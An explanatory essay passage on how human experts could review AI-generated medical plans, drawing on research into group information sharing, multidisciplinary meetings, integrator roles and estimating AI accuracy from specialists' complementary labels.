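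AI can also check handoffs between people. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, gave GPT-5.2 simulated conversations between nurses and asked which items on a checklist they had covered. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses items or reports items that aren't there. It caught every case in which the nurses had communicated a critical action, but only about one in five of its reports that they had done so was correct. Such cases were rare in the test, so that figure is very uncertain. Still, a false report of this kind could reassure a nurse who should be asking a question.

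The model scored 0.84 at spotting when a nurse openly said they didn't know something, but only 0.41 at spotting vague or hedged statements. The two experienced nurses who prepared the correct answers also had trouble with vagueness, agreeing on it only slightly more often than chance would predict. Conway and colleagues give the example of a nurse who says a patient "seems off today". The remark may express a serious concern, but the receiver has to know the patient or the nurse to recognise it.

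## Does it help to bring the specialists together or put a generalist in charge?

A handoff protocol gives facts to a specialist who may not know what they mean, but in a meeting that specialist can ask. If the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist discussed the two-drug plan together, the rheumatologist could mention the ibuprofen and the psychiatrist could explain how citalopram affects platelets. A meeting might close both the information gap and the knowledge gap if someone brings up the right fact and the others act on it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have been testing how often groups do this.

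### A right answer that no member can see

Studies of how groups share information mostly use a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that they hold separately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between two options. Seven facts favour option A and four equally convincing facts favour option B. Everyone knows all four facts for B but only one of the facts for A. The other six are split among the members.

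| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Second member | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Third member | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| The group's combined facts | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A |

Each member knows three facts that favor A and four that favor B, so they would all vote for B, which is the wrong choice. Specialists who divide up the review of an AI's plan can be in the same position, where B is approving the plan and A is sending it back. They have all read the AI's reasons for the plan, but each reason for doubt may be known to only one of them.

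Stasser and Titus tested whether discussion solves the problem by asking groups of four students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones, and each rival had four of each. In some groups, every member read about all of these qualities. In the others, each member read about only two of the best candidate's good qualities but all four of the bad ones, along with a flattering description of at least one rival. Together, the four members still had every fact, and the researchers had told them that their information might differ.

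The best candidate won in 15 of the 18 fully informed groups (83%) but in only 7 of the 38 groups with divided facts (18%). Discussion tended to strengthen members' first impressions. In the groups where everyone's description favoured the same rival, support for that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards, and support for the best candidate fell from 25% to 20%.

The outcome depended mostly on members' initial preferences. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had begun with at least as much support as any other candidate. The seven groups that chose the best candidate even though the facts were divided among their members all included at least two people who already preferred that candidate. Giving members descriptions that split them between two rivals made no significant difference, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to help because the disagreement might make members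 compare their information.

Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were about eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among their members, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The success rate varies with the task, though. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups found the best candidate for a university post. The researchers had told participants that only one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, which reviewers of a treatment plan can't assume. The successful groups were no larger than the others, and their discussions were not reliably longer.

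### Doctors who saw different interviews

Doctors might do better than students, because they practise taking histories and discussing cases. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested 24 teams, each made up of a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern and a medical student. Before the team met, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some of the patient's history appeared in all three versions and some in only one.

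Each team diagnosed two patients. In half of the cases, the right diagnosis depended on information from a single tape, and teams misdiagnosed these cases significantly more often than the others. They also mentioned information that everyone had seen more often than information that only one member had.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers connects the two findings. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, also gave three-person medical teams information about two invented cases, with some facts known to every member and others to only one. Teams made more accurate diagnoses when they brought out more of the facts that only one member knew, but bringing out more of the shared facts did not help. The shared facts also came up earlier, when a team was still forming its first ideas about the illness.

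The medical evidence is narrow. In *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019) searched for studies that combined the opinions of two or more medical experts on a patient's case, excluding those in which the experts only interpreted scans or tissue samples. They found 15, three from Christensen and Larson's group. All three used simulated patients and teams of trainees and students.

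The members of these teams also differed in seniority, not specialty. If the intern mentioned a symptom, the resident could probably see why it mattered. A rheumatologist who hears that a patient takes citalopram may not see why that matters, so a meeting of specialists could fail even after someone mentions the deciding fact. The psychiatrist has no reason to bring up platelets until someone mentions the ibuprofen. The experiments tested only the information gap, and specialists would face the knowledge gap as well.

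### Why the deciding fact goes unmentioned or unheeded

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If only one member knows it, the group hears it 30% of the time. If all three members know it, the group misses it only when all three fail to mention it. That happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, so the group hears the shared fact 66% of the time.

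In the three-person example, the discussion would then include, on average, 2.6 of the four facts for B but only 2.5 of the seven for A. A loses its seven-to-four advantage even though nobody argued unfairly or held anything back. Adding people makes the imbalance worse, because a group of six would hear a shared fact 88% of the time but a fact known to one person still only 30% of the time.

This can't be the whole explanation. The first member in the example would hear, on average, about one new fact for A and none for B. That leaves roughly four facts on each side, which should make the person hesitate. But people give more weight to facts that support what they already think. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of all groups would miss the answer for this reason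 even if their members exchanged every fact. People also reward each other for agreeing. In another experiment the paper describes, participants thought more highly of a partner who mentioned facts that supported their own preference.

Repetition has an effect of its own. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), participants listened alone to a recording about four people applying to share a flat. Everyone heard all the facts, but the recording repeated some of them in slightly different words, which made one of the weaker applicants (B) sound better and the best one (D) sound worse. Participants then rated each applicant from 0 to 100.

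| | Applicant B | Applicant D |
|---|---|---|
| Different good and bad qualities | 3 good, 3 bad | 6 good, 2 bad |
| Mentions on the recording, with repeats | 7 good, 3 bad | 6 good, 4 bad |
| Average rating without repeats | 46 | 60 |
| Average rating with repeats | 56 | 55 |
| Average rating with repeats and a warning to ignore them | 60 | 55 |

Participants clearly preferred D without the repeated statements, but B did about as well once they were included. Telling participants not to count the repeats didn't restore D's lead. In a further experiment, repeats biased the ratings even when they came from the same speaker, so participants were not simply treating them as confirmation from a second speaker.

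A review meeting could easily produce the same bias. If five specialists each begin by going over the AI's reasons for its plan, the group hears those reasons five times and the worry about platelets once. The chair can't fix this just by asking everyone to keep an open mind.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Nicholson and colleagues sort earlier remedies by whether they got groups to share more information and whether they improved the groups' decisions. Each result in this table comes from only one or two experiments, so it might not hold for other tasks.

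| Remedy | Better exchange of information? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the size of the group | No | No |
| Making the group answerable to an outside audience | No | No |
| Training members to be vigilant about information | Yes | No |
| Giving each member an option to argue for | Yes | No |
| Including a minority that disagrees | Yes | Yes |
| Making the group rank all the options | Yes | Yes |
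| Telling everyone who knows more about what | Yes | Yes |

The result for outside audiences matters because a hospital might hope to make reviewers more careful by holding them accountable for an AI's mistakes. Accountability can give reviewers a reason to look for an error, but it doesn't help them find the colleague who has the missing fact.

#### Telling the group who knows what

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave three-person groups a murder mystery to solve. Each member read a version with only some of the crucial clues. Groups mentioned more of these clues and were more likely to identify the murderer when the researchers told everyone which member knew more about which suspect. Telling each member privately that they would get extra information about one suspect had no such benefit. People seem to need to know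 their colleagues' responsibilities as well as their own.

Specialist reviewers already know each other's fields, which should give them an advantage over most groups in these experiments. But the clues in the murder mystery were easy to assign, because each was about one suspect and each suspect had an expert. A bleeding risk caused by a psychiatric drug and a painkiller does not clearly belong to either the psychiatrist or the rheumatologist. The rheumatologist may know that the psychiatrist is the expert on citalopram and still not think to ask about stomach bleeding. A list of roles would help more if it also named a person for each shared risk, such as bleeding, sedation and kidney damage.

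#### Exchanging facts before opinions

A group can also delay its verdicts, because people who know what everyone else thinks pay less attention to the facts that follow. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave people false information about the other members' preferences. Only 28% of them solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who were told nothing about the others' preferences. This happened even when one of the supposed colleagues favoured the right answer.

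The result also held in face-to-face groups. When members discussed the facts before their preferences, 40% of groups found the right answer, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences. Most groups don't wait to share preferences unless someone tells them to. Nicholson and colleagues studied the transcripts of 17 group discussions, and 14 began with a direct request for each member's choice.

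Divided review usually takes the opposite approach. Each specialist submits an approval, and the reviewers meet only if someone objects. An approval is a stated preference, so when the reviewers discuss the plan, they already know that the others were satisfied with their parts. A hospital could instead ask each specialist to submit the facts and risks that matter in their field, circulate these, and then collect verdicts, much as engineers compare written assumptions. This would take little extra work, but 60% of the groups that exchanged facts first still failed.

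Sharing opinions can also help. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* describes a test in which clinicians assessed cases and then revised their assessments. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.3% among those who revised alone, and from 76.3% to 81.3% among those who took part in structured sharing with other clinicians. Colleagues' opinions help to correct individual mistakes when everyone has the same facts, but when each person has different facts, the opinions may all be wrong for the same reason, as in the three-person example.

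#### Imagining that the plan has failed

Nicholson and colleagues tested a method that managers use to find weaknesses in their plans. Each group of four students chose a candidate for university president. The researchers then asked the group to imagine that the appointment had gone badly and to explain why. The group could then keep or change its choice.

In one group, the exercise worked as the researchers hoped. A student read out that the chosen candidate had begun to lose more court cases and asked whether this was on the others' sheets too. The group then realised that its members had different information and switched to the best candidate.

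The results across all 56 groups were less encouraging. Of the 25 groups that had chosen wrongly, 11 switched to the right answer, but of the 31 that had chosen correctly, 18 switched to a wrong one. The number of correct groups therefore fell from 31 to 24. This study had no control group, and after a second study that had one, the researchers reported a positive overall effect on decisions. Still, a group asked to find fault with its choice will find faults whether or not the choice was wrong. A hospital that made its reviewers do this for every AI plan could reject good plans as well as bad ones.

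The discussions also showed why people in a meeting can seem to have shared more information than they have. Some students pretended to recognise facts that were not on their own sheets. A specialist who doesn't want to look ignorant in front of colleagues has at least as much reason to pretend to recognise an unfamiliar drug name. The last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver restates the main points, would make such pretence harder.

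#### Getting everything onto the table

The remedies that improve decisions seem to work mainly by bringing out more information. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, the amount of unshared information a group brought out correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The proportion of the discussion about unshared information correlated at only 0.25.

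This is fairly good news for reviewing AI output, since software can list every fact in a plan and the record, unaffected by fatigue or concern for appearances. But a complete list only supplies missing information, and people who have already made up their minds may read it as selectively as they listen to a discussion.

### Cancer meetings

Medicine's most established meetings of specialists are in cancer care. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses meet regularly to agree on a diagnosis and treatment plan for each patient. Systematic reviews have found that these meetings change some diagnoses and plans, although the proportion varies widely between hospitals and types of cancer. For example, a radiologist who rechecks a scan may realise that a tumour has spread, and the surgeon then cancels the operation.

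A changed plan may be worse than the original, as the student groups that abandoned the right candidate show. A plan may also change because of a mistake within one field, such as when a second pathologist corrects the first one's reading of a tissue sample. Someone would have to sort the changes by cause, not just count them, to find out how many involved a conflict between fields.

Some of the plans made at these meetings are never carried out, often because the patient has other illnesses that make the treatment unsuitable, or does not want it. In both cases, someone outside the meeting knew the reason. The GP may know that the patient has kidney disease, and the patient knows that she would rather not spend months in treatment. The plan can therefore be wrong for her even if every specialist judged the tumour correctly.

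The choice of people in the room makes this likely. One study that Radcliffe and colleagues found, by Gagliardi and colleagues, looked at multidisciplinary cancer conferences. Its 24 doctors were 20 general surgeons, 2 pathologists and 2 oncologists. Nobody in such a group specialises in the heart, the kidneys or old age. *Affordances of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings as Team-Learning Activity* warns that decisions may become less accurate when essential expertise is missing. It also counts patients and their families as sources of expertise, because they know the patient's daily life and priorities.

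An organisation reviewing AI plans would face the same difficulty. If it invited only the specialists whose fields appear in a plan, it would leave out any field the AI overlooked. Inviting every specialist would solve this, but few hospitals could afford it, and the probability calculation suggests that a larger group would spend more of its time on what everybody already knew.

#### Do patients live longer?

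The evidence that cancer meetings improve survival is weak. Most of it compares patients before and after a hospital introduced meetings, or patients who were discussed at a meeting with patients who weren't. Treatment improved over the same years, so later patients would probably have lived longer anyway. Patients who die within days of diagnosis may never be discussed, which would make survival look better among those who were.

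More accurate diagnosis can make survival appear to improve even when nobody lives longer. Suppose a hospital classes four patients as having early cancer, and they live for 10, 10, 10 and 4 years. It classes three others as having advanced cancer, and they live for 2 years each. The averages are 8.5 and 2 years. Specialists at a meeting then look more carefully at the scans and move the patient who lives for 4 years into the advanced group. The averages rise to 10 and 2.5 years, although every patient lives as long as before.

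A trial that randomly assigned patients to a meeting or to ordinary care could avoid these problems, but it would be hard to run in countries where meetings are already standard, because doctors would be reluctant to deny them to half the patients. Cancer meetings may well save lives, but a hospital can't use the survival figures to estimate how much a similar meeting would add to its review of AI plans.

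### One person responsible for the whole patient

A meeting can also leave no one responsible for an issue, since each specialist may assume that a colleague has considered the patient's kidneys. An organisation can prevent this by naming an integrator. The simplest way is to make the chair accountable for the result.

Larson and colleagues found some evidence that people in this position behave usefully. Leaders of the medical teams asked more questions than other members and were more likely to repeat shared facts. As the discussion went on, they also became more likely than the others to repeat facts that had come from only one person. Repetition keeps a fact in the discussion, and the flat-sharing experiment suggests it also gives the fact more weight. But in the medical teams, repeating facts affected which diagnosis the team leaned toward, not how accurate the diagnosis was, so a leader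 who repeats the wrong facts can mislead the group.

A stronger version gives the integrator a separate job. Two approaches in medicine have had randomised trials, with different results.

#### Geriatric assessment and the 3D trial

In comprehensive geriatric assessment, a team led by a specialist in old age examines a frail older patient's illnesses and medicines together with their memory, mood, mobility and living arrangements, then makes one plan covering them all. A Cochrane review that pooled the results of trials found a modest benefit for older people admitted to hospital. Those who had the assessment were more likely to be alive and living in their own homes at follow-up and less likely to be in a nursing home, but the review found no clear reduction in deaths.

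The 3D trial tested a similar idea in UK general practice. Patients with several long-term conditions often have a separate check-up for each disease. The trial replaced these with regular reviews of the whole patient, covering their priorities, mood and medicines. Quality of life, the trial's main outcome, did not improve, but patients reported that their care was better suited to them.

The trials don't show which of several possible reasons explains the difference. One possible reason is that the patients differed. For a frail person who has just arrived in hospital, a single decision, such as stopping a sedative or arranging help at home, can determine whether they ever return home. Most patients who attend a check-up at their GP's surgery are more stable, so a review has less to prevent.

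The approaches were also compared with different kinds of ordinary care. In UK general practice, the GP already coordinates a patient's care to some extent, seeing letters from all the specialists and issuing most of the prescriptions, so a whole-patient review adds to work that is already partly being done. In hospital, an older person may be under a heart specialist or a surgeon who doesn't regard the rest of the patient as their job, so a geriatrician fills a larger gap.

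Geriatric teams can also usually carry out their own plans. They work on the ward, so they can change a prescription the same day and see the result the next morning. A GP practice that reviews a patient a few times a year depends on the patient and on other services to follow its advice. Many patients in the 3D trial also did not receive all their planned reviews.

Finally, the two outcomes are hard to compare. One good decision can change whether someone lives at home, but quality of life depends on pain, breathlessness and low mood, which may persist even if all the treatments are compatible. A review that prevented a few stomach bleeds in a thousand patients would hardly alter the average quality-of-life score. The 3D result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that integrators catch cross-domain errors.

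The geriatric result is also weak evidence for that claim. The assessment includes physiotherapy, help with discharge and a lot of extra attention, and any of these could keep someone out of a nursing home. To isolate the value of integration, researchers would have to give both groups the same services and have an integrator combine the plans for only one group.

#### Medication review

A pharmacist's medication review is a narrower kind of integration and applies more directly to the two-drug plan. The pharmacist checks everything a patient takes, whoever prescribed it, for drugs that conflict, duplicate each other or no longer have a purpose. This closes the responsibility gap for one type of cross-domain error. Dumbreck's team found that a reference book lists many of these conflicts, so the pharmacist doesn't need a specialist from every field.

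The evidence from trials that medication reviews improve prescribing is more consistent than the evidence that they prevent deaths or hospital admissions. Research on handoffs shows the same pattern, and the explanation may be the same, since only a small share of prescribing problems leads to an admission. A medication review also can't catch conflicts that don't involve a drug. The pharmacist would have noticed the combination of citalopram and ibuprofen, but probably not that a surgical team had planned an artery repair before a bowel operation.

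### The price of breadth

An integrator covers several fields and so knows less about each one than its specialists do. In the earlier example of 100 errors, specialist reviewers caught 72 of the 80 errors within single fields and 2 of the 20 cross-domain errors, for a total of 74. Suppose an integrator working alone catches 70% of the single-field errors and 40% of the cross-domain ones. It would catch 56 plus 8, or 64. A hospital that replaced its specialists with this integrator would catch more cross-domain errors but fewer errors overall.

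The integrator is much more useful as an addition to the specialists. The specialists miss 18 cross-domain errors, and if the integrator catches 40% of those, the total caught rises from 74 to about 81. Raising the specialists' accuracy within their own fields from 90% to 99% would produce the same gain. The integrator might also catch some of the eight single-field errors that the specialists missed, but probably not many, because a generalist is likely to miss an error that a cardiologist missed.

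These figures leave out the plans that were already sound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plans are sound, and the integrator corrects 40% of the faulty ones but spoils 5% of the sound ones by changing something a specialist had right. That improves 40 plans and makes 45 worse. An integrator who can overrule specialists could therefore do more harm than good even with a low rate of mistakes, because most plans don't need changing. It would be safer to let the integrator send a plan back with a question for the specialists, who can reject a false alarm. This takes longer, and it works only if the integrator can explain the suspected conflict well enough for a specialist in one of the two fields to judge it.

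Human integrators also succeed partly because their patients resemble one another. A geriatrician doesn't need to know all of medicine, because the same few combinations, such as sedatives and falls or blood thinners and kidney disease, come up every week, and the geriatrician learns from the outcomes. A generalist AI can draw on any field for any patient. It might combine a recent immunology finding with a psychiatric drug and an unusual diet, for a patient unlike any the integrator has seen. Even a very experienced integrator would have no past cases to go on, and would have to ask specialists about fields that the integrator may not realise are relevant.

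The integrator's breadth therefore limits the review. If the AI covers 26 fields and the integrator has a working knowledge of 8, the integrator can judge 28 of the 325 possible pairs of fields, or about 9%. These may include most of the pairs that matter for ordinary patients, as they seem to in geriatrics. A hospital could appoint several integrators with overlapping knowledge, but four who each cover 8 fields could judge at most 112 pairs, about a third of the total. Someone would also have to decide which of them should see each plan.

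## What can be learned from experts who can only rule out answers in their own field?

Yin and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, ask much less of reviewers than the working knowledge of many fields that an integrator needs. They point out that a cardiologist who can't diagnose a difficult case may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. When an expert says that a given answer is wrong without saying which one is right, that judgment is called a complementary label. They show how to combine many such labels to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer, and how to use that estimate to improve an AI system.

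Complementary labels began as a way to label training data faster. Choosing the right category for a picture from a long list takes time, so *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed picking one category at random and asking a crowdworker whether the picture belongs to it. A "no", which is a complementary label, is quick to give but rules out only one category. When the team trained simple models on handwritten digits using only these labels, accuracy fell from about 95% with three digits to at most 59% with all ten. Yin's team asks the same question because a specialist may never be able to find an answer that lies in another field, whereas a crowdworker could find the right category with more time.

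### One question to one specialist

The protocol needs a multiple-choice test with K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. Suppose the AI must decide whether a patient's symptoms come from a disease of the heart, the lungs, the gut or the nerves, so K is 4. For each case, the organisers choose one specialist at random and ask whether the disease is in their field. A "yes" gives the right answer, which is called a full label, while a "no" only rules out one answer, which is called a complementary label. Over 1,000 cases, the specialists will say yes about 250 times and no about 750 times.

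Choosing the rejected answer at random makes every wrong answer equally likely to be rejected. If specialists could choose which answer to reject, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. The AI would rarely have given that answer, so it would look more accurate than it is. Asking for the most plausible wrong answer would tend to make the AI look worse.

### From rejections to an accuracy score

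We can now estimate the AI's accuracy, A, from the cases in which the specialist rejected an answer. Let q be the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the rejected answer.

If the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected answer, because that answer is wrong. If the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them. The AI's answer is therefore the rejected one with probability 1/(K − 1). Since the AI is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases, it gives the rejected answer in a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of them. That share is also 1 − q, so:

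1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible answers and the AI avoids the rejected one 93% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of A = 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 0.79. The AI gave the rejected answer in 7% of cases, but each rejection covers only one of the three wrong answers, so the AI is wrong about 3 × 7% = 21% of the time.

The formula is a special case of a result that *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) derived for training. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true accuracy, but the estimate from a single small sample can still be far off. If the AI happened to avoid the rejected answer only 60% of the time in such a sample, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of −20%.

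### How many rejections equal one full label?

Estimates from complementary labels vary more because the formula multiplies any chance variation in q by K − 1. Yin and colleagues work out how many complementary labels (n_c) give the same precision as a given number of full labels (n_o):

n_c = (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n_o

With four possible answers and an accuracy of 0.8, this is 1 + 2/0.8, or 3.5 complementary labels for each full label. With 16 answers and an accuracy of 0.2, it is 1 + 14/0.2, or 71. The method needs the fewest complementary labels per full label when the AI is accurate and the list of answers is short, but an AI that works across many fields needs a long list.

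The protocol also produces some full labels, because specialists sometimes say yes. The paper gives two ways to combine them with the complementary labels. One averages the two accuracy estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The other finds the accuracy that would make both sets of results most likely. The two methods gave very similar estimates in the experiments.

Suppose the AI's accuracy is 80%, and specialists have answered yes 100 times and no 300 times. The standard deviation is 4.0 percentage points for the estimate from the 100 full labels, 4.3 for the estimate from the 300 complementary labels, and 2.9 for their weighted average. The complementary labels get slightly less weight than the full labels, but they still improve the estimate considerably. With 16 possible answers and 20% accuracy, they would get only about 17% of the weight, even though there would be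 15 of them for every full label.

### Experiments without specialists

Yin and colleagues generated all the labels in their experiments from answer keys instead of asking specialists, because collecting expert judgements on tasks beyond any one person's ability would have cost too much. The experiments therefore test whether the formulas work when every label is correct, but not whether specialists can supply such labels.

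The team began with standard multiple-choice tests and small OpenAI models. On a medical exam with four options per question, GPT-5-nano scored 92.7% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels also averaged 92.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points within each run. On a general test with ten options, the estimate was 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full key, but the standard deviation was about 8 points. An organisation that ran the test only once could easily have got an estimate of 70% or 85%.

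The next experiments used tasks closer to a divided review. One was to sort medical abstracts by type of disease, and another was to identify which of 16 industries a company belonged to from its financial report. The table shows the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation within each run in brackets. The "combined" column uses the weighted average.

| Task | Full labels only | Complementary labels only | Combined |
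|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |
| Financial reports, 496 examples | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
| Financial reports, 3,269 examples | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |

Complementary labels worked well for the medical abstracts. For the smaller set of financial reports, they were almost useless alone because the standard deviation was larger than the estimate. The cost formula predicts this problem when the list of answers is long and the AI is usually wrong.

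Medical abstracts are also easier to classify than patients are to diagnose. Each abstract in the dataset is labeled with a disease category, and the text contains the facts needed to choose one. A patient may have several diseases, and the record may lack the fact that identifies the most important one.

#### Using rejections to improve an AI

The last experiments used complementary labels as a training signal. ADAS and AFlow are programs that design workflows for AI agents, such as having a model write several answers and then choose among them. They try a workflow, score it on practice questions and use the score to design another. The scoring normally requires full labels, but Yin and colleagues used complementary labels instead. In one version the score was q, the share of rejected answers avoided, and in the other it was the accuracy calculated from q. The table shows the chosen workflows'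 percentage accuracy.

| Test | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by calculated accuracy | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

With the better of the two scores, both programs found workflows that beat the hand-designed ones. For the medical abstracts, ADAS found a workflow that first lists the main medical principles in the text and then uses them to choose a category. But the hand-designed workflows weren't found through this kind of search, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the complementary labels.

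The paper attributes the differences between the two scores to the extra variation that the formula introduces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the calculated accuracy rises in a straight line with q, so both scores rank any set of workflows in the same order on the same questions. The differences must come from how the programs use the size of the score when they design the next workflow, or from chance. Chance could matter a good deal, because each test had at most 120 practice questions.

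### What real specialists would change

People make mistakes even when they only have to rule something out. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowdworkers a picture with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to select one that was wrong. With ten categories, 3.93% of the labels they selected actually described the picture. Workers also favoured certain labels, often choosing "airplane" or "automobile" as the wrong one. One training method reached 64% accuracy with computer-generated labels but only 35% with the human ones. The mistakes lowered accuracy more than any other difference between the two sets of labels.

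Asking specialists about answers chosen at random removes the problem of favourites, but they would still make mistakes. If a specialist wrongly rejects the right answer, an AI that gave it appears to have made an error, and the formula magnifies the effect. Suppose 3.93% of rejections are wrong, whether or not the AI was right. An AI with a true accuracy of 79% would appear to score 71% with four possible answers and 33% with 16. Specialists may well be more careful than crowdworkers paid three cents for ten pictures, but their cases would also be harder.

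Uncertainty can also make the estimate too high. The method is meant for experts who can rule answers out more easily than they can confirm them, yet the protocol requires a definite yes or no. Suppose one of the three wrong answers in each case looks plausible, the AI chooses it whenever it makes a mistake, and the specialist in that answer's field declines to judge it half the time. The complementary labels then miss many of the AI's errors, and an AI that is 79% accurate appears to be about 87% accurate.

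Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They treat uncertainty as a kind of labelling error, and suggest adapting existing methods for handling biased labels, mistaken labels and multiple labels per case.

#### Research in 2026

Recent research on complementary labels addresses some of these problems, though mostly for training image classifiers. *CAVA* (2026) scores individual complementary labels to find the ones that are probably wrong. A wrong complementary label is unusually valuable once found, because it can be turned into a full label. If "not heart disease" is wrong, the answer is heart disease.

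In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) call it "too strong" to assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be rejected. Their alternative allows a different rate for each answer, which would suit a hospital where cardiologists are easier to reach than immunologists. It still assumes that when an answer is wrong, the chance that someone rejects it doesn't depend on the details of the case. A specialist who hesitates to reject wrong answers that seem plausible would violate that assumption too.

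Earlier methods of learning from ruled-out answers rarely worked with more than 20 categories. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) improved on this by deliberately making some wrong labels more likely to be chosen than others. They grouped similar pictures and offered the same four candidate labels for every picture in a group, and an AI model chose one that was wrong. The rejected labels therefore helped indicate a picture's group, and so its category. Accuracy rose from 6% to 46% with 100 categories and from 4% to 32% with 200.

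A hospital that copied this approach could no longer use the simple accuracy formula. It would need to know, for each possible right answer, how often its experts reject each of the wrong ones. Researchers usually estimate those rates from a few examples with known answers, but such examples may not exist for the questions that most need oversight.

### Measuring accuracy and catching a mistake

Even a perfect estimate of the AI's accuracy doesn't identify the patients it got wrong. If an AI with 79% accuracy assesses 1,000 patients, it makes 210 mistakes. Suppose one of four specialists, chosen at random for each patient, says whether the case belongs to their field. Two of the four could expose each mistake, because the specialist in the field the AI chose would reject the case and the specialist in the correct field would claim it. These answers would therefore expose about 105 of the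 210 mistakes. With 16 specialists, still only two could expose each mistake, so the answers would expose about 26.

For an individual patient, it makes more sense to ask the specialist in the field of the AI's diagnosis. If the AI diagnoses heart disease, a reliable cardiologist can determine whether it is right. Asking one such question per patient would reveal every mistake and measure accuracy as precisely as full labels do.

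Random questions also produce labels that don't depend on what the AI answered, so researchers can reuse them to score many systems, as they did in the search for better workflows. The specialists also see cases from every field. If they saw only patients the AI had assigned to them, they could confirm its mistakes, because specialists tend to favour diagnoses from their own field, as Scott and Campbell described.

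The hospital could also ask several specialists about each patient. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) presents methods for training on data where each example has several ruled-out answers. If all the answers were reliable, asking a specialist from every field would expose every mistake, but with 16 fields that would take 16 specialists per patient.

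### When no field owns the answer

All these calculations assume that the right answer is on the list and belongs to one specialist, which may not be true in cross-domain cases. Suppose a patient keeps falling because they take a heart drug with a sedative, either of which would be safe alone. The AI has to choose whether the cause is a disease of the heart, the brain, the inner ear or the muscles. All four specialists can correctly rule out their own field, so every answer the AI can choose is wrong.

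The formula nevertheless gives the AI some credit. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Yin and colleagues. Suppose every case is of this kind, so the AI's true accuracy is zero. A specialist chosen at random always says no, and there is a 1/K chance that the rejected answer is the one the AI gave. The AI therefore avoids it with probability q = 1 − 1/K = (K − 1)/K. Putting this into the formula gives:

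A = (K − 1)²/K − (K − 2) = (K² − 2K + 1 − K² + 2K)/K = 1/K

An AI that is always wrong appears to be right 25% of the time when there are four possible answers, and about 6% of the time when there are 16. This happens because the formula is based on K − 1 wrong answers, where K is the number of possible answers, but here there are K wrong answers. A wrong AI therefore gives the rejected answer only once in every K cases, instead of once in every K − 1.

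#### A mixture of ordinary and cross-domain cases

In practice, only some cases would have an answer that no specialist covers. Suppose four specialists review 1,000 cases, and in 200 of them the true answer is a combination outside the list. If the AI is right in 90% of the other 800 and in none of the 200, its true accuracy is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

One randomly chosen specialist answers for each case. In the 800 ordinary cases, about 200 specialists say yes and 600 say no. In the 200 cross-domain cases, every specialist says no. The AI gives the rejected answer in about 70 of the 800 rejections, 20 in ordinary cases and 50 in cross-domain cases. The formula then estimates the AI's accuracy at about 74%, which is close to its true accuracy.

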